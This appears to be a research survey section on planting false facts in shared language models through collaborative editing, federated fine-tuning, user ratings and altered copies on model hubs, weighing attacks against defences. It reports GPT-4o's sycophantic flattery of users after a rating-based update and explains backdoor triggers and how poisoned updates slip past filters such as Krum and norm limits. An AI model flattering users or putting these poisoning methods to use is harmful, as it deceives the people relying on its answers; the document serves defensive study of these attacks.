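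The same weakness exists in joint training, where servers commonly weight each client by the amount of data it says it has. *Federated Learning* (2021) notes that unreliable users can report a false dataset size to change how the server combines the updates. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) tested this on image recognition with 20 clients, eight of which had trained on only 100 images each but claimed to have 2,500, a normal amount. Accuracy fell by 20% under two standard defences, while two better-known attacks reduced it by 2% to 5%. The paper also describes clients claiming unusually large amounts of data, but leaves this version untested because the server could notice it more easily.

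*Probabilistic Inference for Learning from Untrusted Sources* (2021) describes a method by Portnoy and Hendler that caps the weights participants report, which limits what they can gain by lying. A server for joint editing could likewise cap the size of each key statistic and the number of edits each client can submit per round. This would stop the empty update with the huge statistic and reduce the effect of the ninefold exaggeration, but it would not stop a client from planting one false fact with an honest statistic.

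### Falsehoods that outlast the round

Joint editing goes on for many rounds, and early edits weaken as later ones accumulate. When Zheng and colleagues ran 1,000 further rounds on GPT-2 XL, edit success for the original facts fell from 89.7% to 69.8%. It fell only to 82.3% when they added the key statistics of past edits to C, so that MEMIT treats those edits as existing knowledge to preserve.

The same change would make a false edit harder to correct once the server had accepted it. In the toy example, a correction normally moves the output halfway to the true answer. If C includes the false edit's statistic, the correction moves the output only a third of the way, or 1/11 of the way if the client overstated that statistic ninefold. An exaggerated statistic would keep weakening corrections long after the round in which the client sent it. Zheng and colleagues did not test corrections, since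 none of the later edits in their experiment contradicted earlier ones. A server that uses this method would need to remove a bad edit's statistic from C as well as the edit from the weights.

### When clients contradict each other

CollabEdit has a procedure for conflicts between clients acting in good faith. To measure the harm from such conflicts, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo write a contradictory version of each of 5,000 edit requests, and distributed both versions among the clients. They counted how often the model's top answer was the object from the original request, a stricter test than comparing two probabilities. The contradictions lowered this share from 92% to 49% on GPT-J and from 58% to 24% on GPT-2 XL.

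This is the closest research on joint editing has come to testing sabotage. Contradicting an edit evidently cancels much of its effect. But the experiment used one contradiction for every original edit, spread over all the clients, so it does not show what a single client could do with a few.

The procedure begins when clients notice that some of their edits work badly in the merged model and report this to the server. The server then decides which of the conflicting edits to keep, using a rule fixed in advance, such as first come, first served. The client whose edit is kept strengthens it with related facts, and the server uses only that client's update for the disputed fact. In a test with 1,000 pairs of conflicting edits, the model output the chosen answer in 37% of cases before the procedure and 77.6% afterwards.

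If the first edit to arrive is false, it is the one kept. The related facts then reinforce it, and the 77.6% success rate becomes the success rate of the falsehood. Zheng and colleagues note that their test offers no objective standard for deciding which edit should stay. They also say that an edit in a later round naturally overwrites an earlier one, so a liar who arrives second can try again later, although elsewhere in the paper they list conflicts between rounds among those that need the two-stage procedure. In either case, the rule selects edits by when they arrive and takes no account of evidence.

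Because the procedure relies on reports, a dishonest client can also report a correct edit as faulty, and the server, which has not seen either request, cannot tell a malicious report from a justified one. The procedure also misses a false statement that a hospital plants about a drug nobody else is editing, because a conflict arises only if two clients edit the same fact. To find such a falsehood, clients would have to test the merged model on facts they have not edited.

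### Hiding edit requests or reviewing them

Institutions would join a system like CollabEdit because they do not have to disclose their edit requests, but this confidentiality makes most of these problems harder to solve. If the server could read the requests, a reviewer could look up a suspicious claim, ask the client for its source and settle a conflict on the merits.

The protection clients get in return is weaker than it looks. Zheng and colleagues argue that KᵢKᵢ⊤ hides the keys because, once a client edits at least two facts, infinitely many sets of keys produce the same matrix. They also trained an attack model to reconstruct the text of the requests. It came close when it had the raw keys, which clients in FedLEKE upload. When it had only KᵢKᵢ⊤ for eight or more requests, its reconstructions were little more similar to the originals than random texts are to each other.

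The mathematical argument does not rule out identifying the edited subjects, however, because all the sets of keys that produce the same matrix span the same directions. Someone with a list of possible subjects can compute a key for each and check which keys lie in that span. Sun and colleagues used a test of this kind on weight updates alone and identified over 99% of the edited subjects in one experiment. Sugawara and Okada concede that their statistic does not guarantee privacy and that it exposes the key directions when a client has made only a few edits.

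They also outline a stronger protection called secure aggregation, in which clients encrypt their contributions so that only the totals are revealed. This could work for FedAlphaEdit because its server needs only two sums over all clients. Nobody has built it for joint editing yet. It would stop the operator from identifying an individual client's subjects, but it would also rule out every check on individual clients, including caps on their statistics. At present, a server that has kept the separate updates and statistics can rerun the merge without a client that turns out to be dishonest. With secure aggregation, the server could not do this or tell which client had sent the false edit.

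*OneEdit* (Zhang, Xi and colleagues, 2024) lets users type edit requests in plain language. A small language model turns each request into a subject, a relation and an object, which the system compares with a knowledge graph, a database of such statements. If the graph contains a different object for the same subject and relation, the system subtracts the stored weight update of the earlier edit and then applies the new one. This avoids much of the damage from repeated editing. When three users in turn changed the same facts in GPT-J, locality, which measures how well edits leave unrelated facts unchanged, was 98% with OneEdit and 33% with plain MEMIT.

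OneEdit's requests are readable and so could be reviewed, but the system does not review them. It checks each request against the graph for contradictions and keeps the newest one, whether or not it is true. The test edits were false statements about politicians and academics, and the system accepted them. It also looks up related facts in the graph and edits those, so that the change carries over to other questions. With these extra edits, GPT-J answered 71% of one-step reasoning questions about the politicians in line with the edit, up from 40%. A falsehood that got into OneEdit would therefore affect more related answers than one inserted by an ordinary MEMIT edit. Zhang and colleagues say that operators could identify malicious edits and roll them back, but they did not test this, and they describe the system's security as rudimentary.

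Institutions may be able to use different designs for different edits. Clients could submit public information, such as a new dosage guideline or a published banking rule, as readable requests with a source, and use the hidden channel only for private facts. The server could then compute the keys of well-known drugs and regulations and refuse hidden updates that overlap strongly with them. It would probably also refuse some honest edits about related subjects, and false statements about subjects whose keys it had not computed would still get through.

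## Hostile participants in joint training: Safe-FedLLM and FedLNS

In joint training, or federated learning, clients train the shared model on their own text and send the resulting changes, whereas in joint editing a client sends the result of a formula. Researchers have experimented with hostile clients in joint training for years, so their work is the obvious place to look for defences against planted facts.

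### A round of federated fine-tuning

Federated fine-tuning adapts a finished language model to new tasks. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The server sends every client the same model and an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights. Each client trains the adapter on its own examples, leaves the rest of the model unchanged, and sends the adapter back. The server, which never sees the examples, averages the adapters and sends out the result for the next round. This often continues for 100 rounds or more.

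Most adapters use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). The client leaves a large weight matrix W alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the change to W:

$$\Delta W = BA$$

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the client trains and sends only 65,536 numbers.

Let Δᵢ be the change that client i sends and nᵢ the number of examples it trained on. Plain averaging gives

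$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \sum_i \frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j}\,\Delta_i$$

Averaging dilutes each client's contribution, unlike CollabEdit's merge, but a client can push in the same direction again in every round.

### How the standard defences treat an outlier

Suppose five clients each propose a change to the same weight. Four honest clients send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5, which average 1.1, and a saboteur sends 10.

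| Rule | What the server does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | Averages all five | 2.88 |
| Median | Takes the middle value | 1.1 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest, averages the rest | 1.2 |
| Norm limit of 2 | Shrinks larger updates to 2, then averages | 1.28 |
| Krum | Keeps only the update closest to its neighbours | 1.0 |
| Multi-Krum | Averages the most central updates, here four | 1.1 |

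Krum scores each update by summing the squared distances to its nearest neighbours. With two neighbours, the score is 0.05 for the client that sent 1.0 and about 151 for the saboteur. Real updates contain millions of numbers. The median and the trimmed mean treat each number separately, while a norm limit uses the length of the whole update and Krum uses its position.

All these rules assume that a harmful update looks unusual. If the saboteur sends 1.4 instead of 10, Multi-Krum keeps it and drops the honest 1.5. In *Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) confirmed, using language models, that filters based on distance or similarity have trouble catching malicious updates made to resemble honest ones.

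### Safe-FedLLM: a filter trained on known attacks

In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) first measured how much harm malicious clients do. They gave ten clients 500 examples each and picked three clients at random to train in each of 100 rounds. Honest clients trained Llama 3.1 8B on real chatbot conversations, and malicious ones trained it on harmful answers. With only honest clients, the model scored 90.8 out of 100 on a rule-based safety test. The score fell to 60.8 with two malicious clients and to 45.8 with five. The score on a test of general answer quality did not fall, so an operator who monitored only quality would not have noticed the drop in safety.

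Their filter is a simple classifier. Before the joint training starts, the researchers train it on updates they know to be honest or malicious. It uses only the direction of the change in the B matrices of the model's first layer. The server multiplies each client's weight in the average by a trust score. If the trust scores in a round average less than 0.2, the server skips the round.

In the most accurate version, each client trains a second "shadow" adapter that the server uses only for checking. The classifier examines it after every training step, and the trust score is the share of steps that pass, raised to the seventh power. A client that fails half the checks therefore keeps less than 1% of its weight.

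With three malicious clients among the ten, this version scored 91.9 on the safety test. Multi-Krum scored 60.2, and the trimmed mean scored 51.5, about the same as plain averaging at 51.7. With a different set of honest conversations, Multi-Krum did worse than plain averaging. The set-up explains part of this failure. The server draws three of the ten clients each round, so malicious clients are in the majority in about 18% of rounds, and rules that favor the majority then favor the malicious updates.

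The shadow version caught at least 99% of the malicious updates and flagged at most 0.6% of the honest ones. Two simpler versions without the second adapter caught nearly as many but flagged between 2.5% and 18% of the honest updates.

These figures are for attacks the classifier had been prepared for, because Tao and colleagues trained it on other samples from the same collections of harmful text that the malicious clients used. They acknowledge that the classifier also needs every client to start from the same adapter values, and that a different base model may require a new classifier. Each client trains its shadow adapter on its own computer, so a dishonest client could train the shadow adapter on harmless examples and the real one on something else.

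### FedLNS: a filter without attack samples

*FedLNS* needs no examples of attacks. Its filter uses only the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a transformer and contain few weights. The server records how each client's training changed these weights and compares the changes with the median of the latest records from all clients it has seen. It then uses a statistical test to decide whether the clients in the current round form one group or two. If there are two, it keeps the group closer to the median.

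In the experiments, 20 of 200 clients took part in each round. Malicious clients replaced every word the model was meant to predict with a random one. The table gives the perplexity of a small GPT-style model (lower is better).

| Rule | No malicious clients | 40% malicious clients | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1,243 | 1,591 | 28% |
| Median | 1,485 | 1,751 | 18% |
| Trimmed mean | 1,242 | 1,689 | 36% |
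| Norm limit | 1,809 | 2,684 | 48% |
| Multi-Krum | 1,242 | 1,450 | 17% |
| FedLNS | 1,247 | 1,282 | 2.8% |

FedLNS did best even though the researchers set up the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum using the true share of malicious clients. Some defences made the model worse when nobody attacked, as the first column shows. Perplexity was 19% higher with the median than with plain averaging, and 46% higher with the norm limit.

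But a perplexity of about 1,250 means the model predicted the next piece of text only as well as if it were choosing among 1,250 equally likely options. The 2019 model GPT-2 XL scored 17.8 in experiments by Holmov and colleagues, although on different text. The FedLNS models were small and started from random weights, so they can hardly have learned any facts for a saboteur to change. The experiment shows that the filter detects clients that train on nonsense, which is much easier than detecting one false statement among true ones.

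The filter's reliance on normalisation layers also limits its use against planted facts. LoRA normally leaves these layers frozen, so the filter would have nothing to compare. Where clients do train the whole model, one of them could train honestly and then add a ROME edit, which changes only a feed-forward matrix. That client's normalisation layers would look the same as an honest client's. *FedLNS* explicitly treats attackers who imitate honest changes to these layers as out of scope.

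### Would these defences catch one false fact?

The attacks in both studies change the model's behaviour broadly, but a client trying to plant one false fact can train mostly on honest examples. Suppose its update combines an honest part of length 1 with a false part of length 0.1 at right angles to it. The false part moves the update by 0.1, while two honest updates of length 1 that point in fairly similar directions (with a cosine similarity of 0.8) are 0.63 apart. A filter that measures distance would therefore be unlikely to detect the false part.

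With ten clients, averaging shrinks the false part to 0.01 per round. If no other client has text about the subject, nothing pushes the model back, and the false part could add up to 1 after 100 rounds. If one honest client pushes just as hard towards the truth, the two cancel out. Real training is less regular because the push weakens as the model learns the falsehood, but the example shows why rare subjects are easier targets.

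Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, tested this idea on image and text models. They chose inputs that honest clients hardly ever have, such as photographs of Southwest Airlines planes labelled as trucks, favourable tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos labelled as negative, and sentences about Athens that the model was to complete with an unfavourable word. The attacks needed only 0.5% to 1% of clients to be malicious. Malicious clients that kept their updates small enough got past norm limits, Krum and Multi-Krum. The attacks weakened as honest clients held more of the same rare cases with correct labels, but were still fairly strong when honest clients held half of them.

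Earlier work had suggested that norm limits and a little added noise would largely stop such attacks. In *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) explain the disagreement by separating common inputs from rare ones. A norm limit stopped attacks on common inputs by a hostile client that took part in every round, with hardly any loss of accuracy. It had only a limited effect on rare inputs, because a model has to memorise rare examples to get them right and will memorise false ones just as readily.

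Lycklama and colleagues also built a system in which each client encrypts its update and proves cryptographically that the update is within the limit. Some checks on individual clients are therefore still possible under secure aggregation. A server for joint editing could perhaps cap key statistics in the same way, though nobody seems to have tried.

More recent tests with language models have used backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a trigger phrase appears. These are narrower than the attacks on Safe-FedLLM and so closer to a planted fact. In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) let up to four of ten clients plant backdoors in models with about seven billion weights. Because the malicious clients share a goal, their updates resemble one another more than honest updates do. FedGraph links clients with similar updates in a network and excludes those whose position in it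 differs from the majority's. On one task it caught 95.5% of the malicious updates and flagged 2.3% of the honest ones. FLAME, an older filter, caught 16% of the malicious updates and flagged half of the honest ones.

The method relies on similarities between saboteurs, so it has nothing to compare when there is only one. It also became less reliable when the clients' data differed strongly, as the data of a children's hospital and a cancer clinic would. In that test, the detection rate for one of the five attacks fell to 56%, with 15% false alarms.

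An attacker may not need to be a client, because honest clients can unknowingly train on poisoned text, for example from public collections. Zhao and colleagues studied this case with two sets of factual questions, using the word "Firstly" or a meaningless string as the trigger for a wrong answer. When 10% of the training data was poisoned, with the poisoned examples spread over all ten clients, the trigger worked in 93% to more than 99% of cases, while accuracy on ordinary questions stayed largely intact. The filters Krum and FreqFed kept the success rate near zero as long as fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data, but failed beyond that point. Honest clients can read their own data, so checking it before training would help, as Zhao and colleagues suggest.

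The same study contains the best evidence that averaging protects against a single source. When only one client in ten had poisoned examples, and these were a tenth of its data, the trigger worked less than 1% of the time even without a filter. But that client was honest and didn't try to strengthen the effect, as a saboteur could by using a larger share of false examples or enlarging its update up to the norm limit. Honest training also counteracts a trigger more than it would an obscure false fact, because every ordinary question trains the model to answer normally, and adding "Firstly" hardly changes the question.

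None of these experiments planted a false fact without a trigger. They suggest that the filters would probably miss one, and that its success would depend on how much correct text about the subject the other clients have. Nearly every hospital would have text that contradicts a false claim about aspirin, but perhaps none would have text that contradicts one about a drug for a rare disease. Retraining a classifier like Safe-FedLLM's on false facts might not help, because a true and a false statement about the same drug can change the weights in much the same way.

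### Honest clients with rare knowledge

As in joint editing, a rule that discards outliers can also discard correct contributions, such as those from the only hospital that treats a rare disease.

Wang and colleagues observed this when they gave one honest client 588 extra, correctly labelled photographs of WOW Airlines planes. Krum kept the attacker out, but it also rejected the honest client as too different from the others, and the shared model was poor at recognising these planes. Without Krum, the model recognised them better but also learned the attacker's false label. In another test, ten honest clients shared some of the Southwest photographs, and Krum never selected any of these clients. Multi-Krum occasionally did, but only when several of them took part in the same round.

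A server could therefore put clients with the same speciality into the same round, so that they confirm one another's rare knowledge, but two saboteurs working together could exploit this. Grouping might also backfire with a filter like FedGraph, which treats unusually close agreement within a minority as a sign of an attack and so could reject three specialist hospitals whose updates agree. Krum could still reject a specialist hospital that has no similar clients in its round. Someone would have to read the examples behind the updates to tell honest specialists from conspirators, but clients join federated training to avoid sharing those examples.

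## Planting facts through user ratings: the LLM Hypnosis experiments

Users of a public chatbot have much less power over the model than a hospital does in joint training. They don't send weights or training files, and the operator can read the conversations they rate. But anyone can open an account, and operators train on ratings from ordinary users. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one such user could plant a false fact using only questions and ratings.

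### From a click to a weight update

When a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, the operator stores the rating along with the conversation. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has otherwise opted out of training. The operator can train the chatbot directly on these records, or it can train a separate reward model to predict ratings and then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

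Hillel and colleagues tested direct training with two methods. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) learns from single ratings, and DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) learns from pairs of answers to the same question, one of which the user preferred. Both compare the model with a frozen copy from before the training:

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model answers question x with y, and π_ref is the same probability for the frozen copy. At the start r is 0, and it reaches about 0.69 once the answer has become twice as probable. For a rating f, which is +1 for thumbs up and −1 for thumbs down, KTO minimises

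$$1 - \sigma\big(f\beta\,[\,r(x,y) - z_0(x)\,]\big)$$

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, β is a constant, and z₀ measures how far the model has drifted from the copy on that question. A thumbs up therefore makes the answer more probable, and a thumbs down makes it less so. For a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, DPO minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(x,y_+) - r(x,y_-)\,]\big)$$

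which widens the gap between the two. Neither formula contains a term for whether an answer is true.

Thumbs ratings suit KTO, which can learn from ratings of single answers, whereas DPO requires a comparison of two. Operators lose little by using single ratings. Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta found in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) that a reward model trained on single ratings was 3% less accurate at predicting preferences than one trained on pairs.

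### What an ordinary user can do

The attacker chooses the question and the rating but cannot write the answer, so the model has to produce the falsehood itself, which it would rarely do in reply to a plain question. Hillel and colleagues get around this by including a true and a false answer in the question and wording it so that the model picks between them more or less at random. The attacker then rewards the false answer.

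The attack works best when the model gives the false answer about half the time. If the model gives it with probability p, the attacker can upvote it in a fraction p of attempts. Each upvote shifts the model's preference in proportion to 1 − p, because training has less effect on a model that already favours the answer. The average shift per attempt is therefore proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.01 or 0.99. In tests, GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time, Qwen 2.5-7B 47% and Zephyr-7B 68%, so even a strong model followed the request.

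Hillel and colleagues constructed the records that such a user would leave behind, without using a live service, and mixed them with ordinary rated answers from a public collection. In the main experiments, 200 of the 2,000 examples were poisoned. The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with seven billion weights, and checked the results on Qwen 2.5-7B. Some of the falsehoods described imaginary animals, and others were financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 in one day. A third set rewarded insecure code that skips the check of a website's security certificate.

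To find an upper bound, the researchers first put false answers directly into the training data, which an ordinary user cannot do. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice trials and repeated it in 93% of its answers to open questions. Its score on a shortened version of MMLU fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. Training on ratings can therefore change a model's factual answers, although earlier research had mostly described changes in tone, style and safety behaviour.

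The table compares this with what a user could achieve through ratings alone. It shows the percentage of answers that matched the attacker's aim when 200 of the 2,000 examples were poisoned.

| Attack | Training | Two-option questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access to the data | KTO | 97 | 93 |
| Ratings, imaginary animals | KTO | 51 to 65 (5 before) | About as before |
| Ratings, false financial news | KTO | 81 (34 before) | About as before |
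| Ratings, insecure code | KTO | 53 | 60 |
| Ratings, imaginary animals | DPO | 11 | 5 |

Random guessing between two options would score 50%, so the 51% for imaginary animals means the model went from rejecting the falsehood to guessing. The 65% score is clearly above chance, and comes from rated conversations that also contained the question other users would ask.

The attack on facts mostly failed on open questions, which matter more because people rarely give a chatbot two answers to choose from. Even with 5,000 examples, 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its original answers about the animals and the financial news. It repeated the falsehood only when the researchers used 10,000 examples and poisoned half of them, and then in 16% of its answers. The researchers trained the models for the open questions with different settings, which may explain part of the gap between these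 results and the two-choice results.

Insecure code was much easier to plant than false facts. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ratings can more easily strengthen an existing behavior than introduce a claim that contradicts what the model has learned. If so, ratings are better suited to worsening a flaw that a shared model already has than to planting a specific false fact.

The researchers describe DPO's effects as comparable to KTO's, but their numbers show a much weaker attack with DPO. It is unclear from their wording whether the 11% they report for DPO is the share of false choices or the increase over the original model. Either way, it is far below KTO's result with the same poisoned examples.

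### How many ratings one person could supply

In another test, with false financial news, Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 clean ones. The model still chose the false headline in 73% of two-option questions. One person could easily rate 100 answers, but a large operator has far more than 10,000 examples, so those ratings would be a smaller share of its data.

Users of Meta's chatbot react with a heart to about 0.1% of messages. Han and colleagues at Meta built a training set of one million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%, or 100,000. An attacker who gives a heart to 100 answers supplies as many hearts as other users leave on about 100,000 messages. But 100 examples would be only 0.01% of Meta's training set, a hundredth of the lowest share for which Hillel and colleagues report a result. To reach the 10% in their main experiments, the attacker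 would need to supply 100,000 examples.

Operators have disclosed little about how they filter ratings. Researchers at Meta tried removing conversations in which users had withheld hearts from justified refusals, but this barely helped. They ultimately applied no major filtering and kept adversarial examples in the data, relying on a separate safety reward to limit the damage. OpenAI's page on training data mentions only the removal of personal information, though the company may well have undisclosed filters. According to Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer*, the company turns users' responses to its coding model into rewards and can release a new version every five hours, which can leave very little time for review. Coding assistants that learn this quickly deserve particular attention because insecure code was the easiest thing to plant.

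User ratings have already helped cause an unwanted change in a widely used model, without any known attack. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The company began to withdraw the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added thumbs ratings as a reward signal, which, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The update had done well in the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it beforehand liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

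The incident confirms that ratings can affect everyone who uses a model and that the change can get past an experienced operator's tests. It is weaker evidence about planted facts, because the ratings came from a very large number of people pushing in roughly the same direction, and they changed the model's manner rather than its factual claims.

Newer training methods may give users more control than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings do. In *LLM Hypnosis*, the attacker could rate the model's answers but not write them. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method in which the model learns from the user's next message, such as a correction. An attacker could state the falsehood there as if correcting the model. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not by itself distinguish honest signals from hostile ones.

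### Does the number of poisoned examples matter more than their share?

Ratings from millions of honest users may not protect a large chatbot from a few malicious ones. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that diluting poisoned data with clean data offers much less protection than it would if only the poisoned share mattered. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and added documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

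The same pattern appeared when they fine-tuned finished chat models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

Hillel and colleagues report a similar pattern for ratings in their two-option tests on financial news, where success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They attribute this to the poisoned examples all shifting the model in the same direction, while ratings on other subjects hardly counteract them. Rare subjects are easier targets in joint training for the same reason.

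The figure of 250 does not apply to attacks through ratings, though. Souly and colleagues let the attacker write the training text, which a user who only rates answers cannot do. Their triggers also occurred nowhere in the clean data, so nothing contradicted them, whereas honest users may downvote a false claim about a familiar subject. In the experiments of Hillel and colleagues, 2,000 poisoned ratings had no visible effect on answers to open questions. Using 5,000 had some effect, but these made up half of the data, so the result does not show whether the effect depended on their number or their share.

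The attacker's share of the ratings can also matter before training starts. If an operator trains on a random tenth of its ratings, an attacker who submitted 1,000 has about 100 left. Large operators that collect more ratings than they need get this protection without extra effort, unless they select the rarest or most emphatic ratings.

### Limiting and comparing users

One control is to cap how many ratings from each account can enter training. With a cap of 20 per subject, an attacker would need five accounts to supply 100 ratings on one subject and 250 to supply 5,000. This only helps if accounts are hard to create in bulk. Privacy rules also complicate it. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company separates feedback from the user's ID before using it. An operator that does this has to apply the cap before it removes the ID.

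Operators could also judge how trustworthy each user is from all of that user's ratings. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested this with a small classifier for offensive messages. Half of the simulated users were hostile and mislabelled most of what they submitted. The classifier's error rate was 31% without protection, 19% when the researchers removed individual suspicious labels, and 12% when they also took each user's other labels into account. But no method helped when the hostile users submitted only subtly offensive messages and marked them all as harmless, and judging whole accounts raised the error from 21% to at least 28%. An account created to plant one fact would behave in much the same way, submitting only false answers and marking them all as good.

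A stronger barrier would be to ignore a new factual claim until, say, three unrelated users had approved it. But at Meta's rate of one heart per thousand messages, a question would have to come up about 3,000 times before its answers collected three hearts, so the rule would discard most ratings on rare subjects, including those from the few experts who know them. It would also not help against popular errors, since the users who approved of a flattering GPT-4o were unrelated too.

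### Keeping ratings from teaching facts

Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky. A less drastic option is to let ratings influence only the tone of answers. The Meta researchers unintentionally came close to this. Their reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so they considered it useful only for tone and style, and combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. Such a reward model might also fail to pass on a planted fact, but Hillel and colleagues did not test attacks on reward models.

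The operator can do without ratings for some tasks. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training in which a fixed rule scores the model's answers, for example by checking the result of a calculation. This training uses no outside preferences, so an attacker has none to poison. The method works for mathematics and for code that a program can test, but no simple rule can check most statements about drugs or companies.

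*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, September 2026) gives mixed evidence on whether another language model could filter out ratings that reward false answers. The researchers had models revise flawed answers with and without user feedback, then looked at real conversations in which only the revision based on feedback had fixed the problem. A strong judge model chose that revision in 34% to 54% of cases, often favouring better style over the correction. It did worst on problems that a similar model could not fix alone. Such a filter could therefore reject honest corrections where they would help most, and might miss falsehoods about the same obscure subjects.

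The study tested neither malicious feedback nor training, and its labels for the real conversations agreed only weakly with human annotators' labels. More encouragingly, when the researchers changed one name or number in an otherwise good answer, the judge preferred the original 99.4% of the time. This suggests that a filter should compare the rated answer with the model's usual answer to the same question and look only at the factual claims that differ.

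The operator can read rated conversations, unlike the hidden updates in joint editing. In the attack by Hillel and colleagues, the false statement appears in the user's own message before the model repeats it. An operator could leave out positive ratings for answers that only repeat a claim the user supplied, though this would also exclude ratings from some honest conversations about translation or proofreading. It could also extract the factual claims from all the rated conversations, including the attacker's, and ask the model about them before and after each round of training. If the operator wants ratings to affect only tone, any changed answer is a reason to hold back the release.

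## An edited copy on a public hub: PoisonGPT

Someone can publish a model on a hub without depending on anyone else's training run. Daniel Huynh and Jade Hardouin of the company Mithril Security showed this openly in July 2023, in a demonstration they called PoisonGPT.

### The edit and the upload

In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe altering GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion weights from the research group EleutherAI. They downloaded it from EleutherAI's Hugging Face page and used ROME to make an edit with "first man who landed on the moon" as the subject and Yuri Gagarin as the new object. When they asked the edited model who first set foot on the moon, it named Gagarin, who was actually the first person in space. It answered a second question normally. In their scenario, the victim is a school that uses the model as a history tutor.

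To find out whether a standard test would reveal the edit, they ran the original and edited models on ToxiGen, a benchmark of hateful and harmless statements about minority groups. Accuracy differed by only 0.1%, or about one answer in a thousand. They published only this difference, not the two scores. ToxiGen doesn't test knowledge of history, so the result mainly confirms that ROME had not broken the model.

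Huynh and Hardouin also write that the model stays accurate on every prompt except the target one. They offer little evidence for this claim, which is unlikely to be true. In EditRisk-Bench's tests on a newer model, ROME changed more than half of the answers it should have left alone, mostly on closely related subjects. The edit was probably also incomplete. ROME edits work in only one direction, so a student who asked what Neil Armstrong was famous for might well have got the right answer.

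For the upload, they opened an account called EleuterAI, the developer's name without the "h". According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), the page carried a warning that the account was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but the warning did not mention the false fact.

### Hugging Face's response

People downloaded the model a little over 40 times before Hugging Face disabled the page. Brigitte Tousignant, the company's head of communications, told Vice that intentionally deceptive content violates its rules. By then Huynh and Hardouin had publicly admitted that the model was malicious, so the takedown is not evidence that Hugging Face could have found the edit on its own. Mithril Security had been in touch with Hugging Face beforehand but had not said it would upload the model.

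Huynh thought real harm was unlikely. He was fairly sure that the people who downloaded the model knew about the edit and wanted to study it. He doubted that anyone had left out the "h" by accident or put the model to practical use, and he described GPT-J as a base model that was not very powerful.

Mithril Security was also developing a product to sell, AICert, meant to prove cryptographically which data and code a model came from. Its article about PoisonGPT invited readers to join the waiting list. Tousignant said that this framing served as an advertisement. In her view, the demonstration had really exposed how little anyone can find out about models' training data. But she agreed that provenance is a key issue, and conceded that current ways of examining a model can miss important parts of its behaviour.

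### Was the misspelled name the real weakness?

It is fair to object that the deception depended mostly on the name. Attackers on ordinary software sites have long used names that differ by a letter from a well-known one, a trick known as typosquatting, which works just as well when the file contains no edited fact. Hugging Face allows only EleutherAI's own administrators to upload under the correct name. A user who followed the link from EleutherAI's site would never have reached the fake page, and one who did reach it could have read the warning. Huynh and Hardouin concede that the use of a false name is easy to defend against because it relies on a user's mistake.

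But they also call impersonation optional, and the fact that altered copies are normal on hubs supports them. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate* cites more than 113,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Qwen, Alibaba's model family. Publishers shrink a model so that it runs on a laptop, train it for medicine or law, or remove its refusals. Any of them could add a false fact about a drug and publish the result under their own name. Comparing the file with Alibaba's original would not help much, because the two are supposed to differ.

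PoisonGPT was presented as an exact copy of the original model, so anyone who compared the two models' cryptographic hashes would have noticed the edit within minutes, though not what it was. A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, and changing even one weight produces a completely different code. Model signing, a way to verify who released a file, extends the same idea.

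To check an adapted model, the hub would have to test its behaviour, but the EditRisk-Bench results showed that changing a single fact hardly affects scores on general benchmarks. Most benchmarks are also public, so an attacker can read the questions and choose a fact they don't cover.

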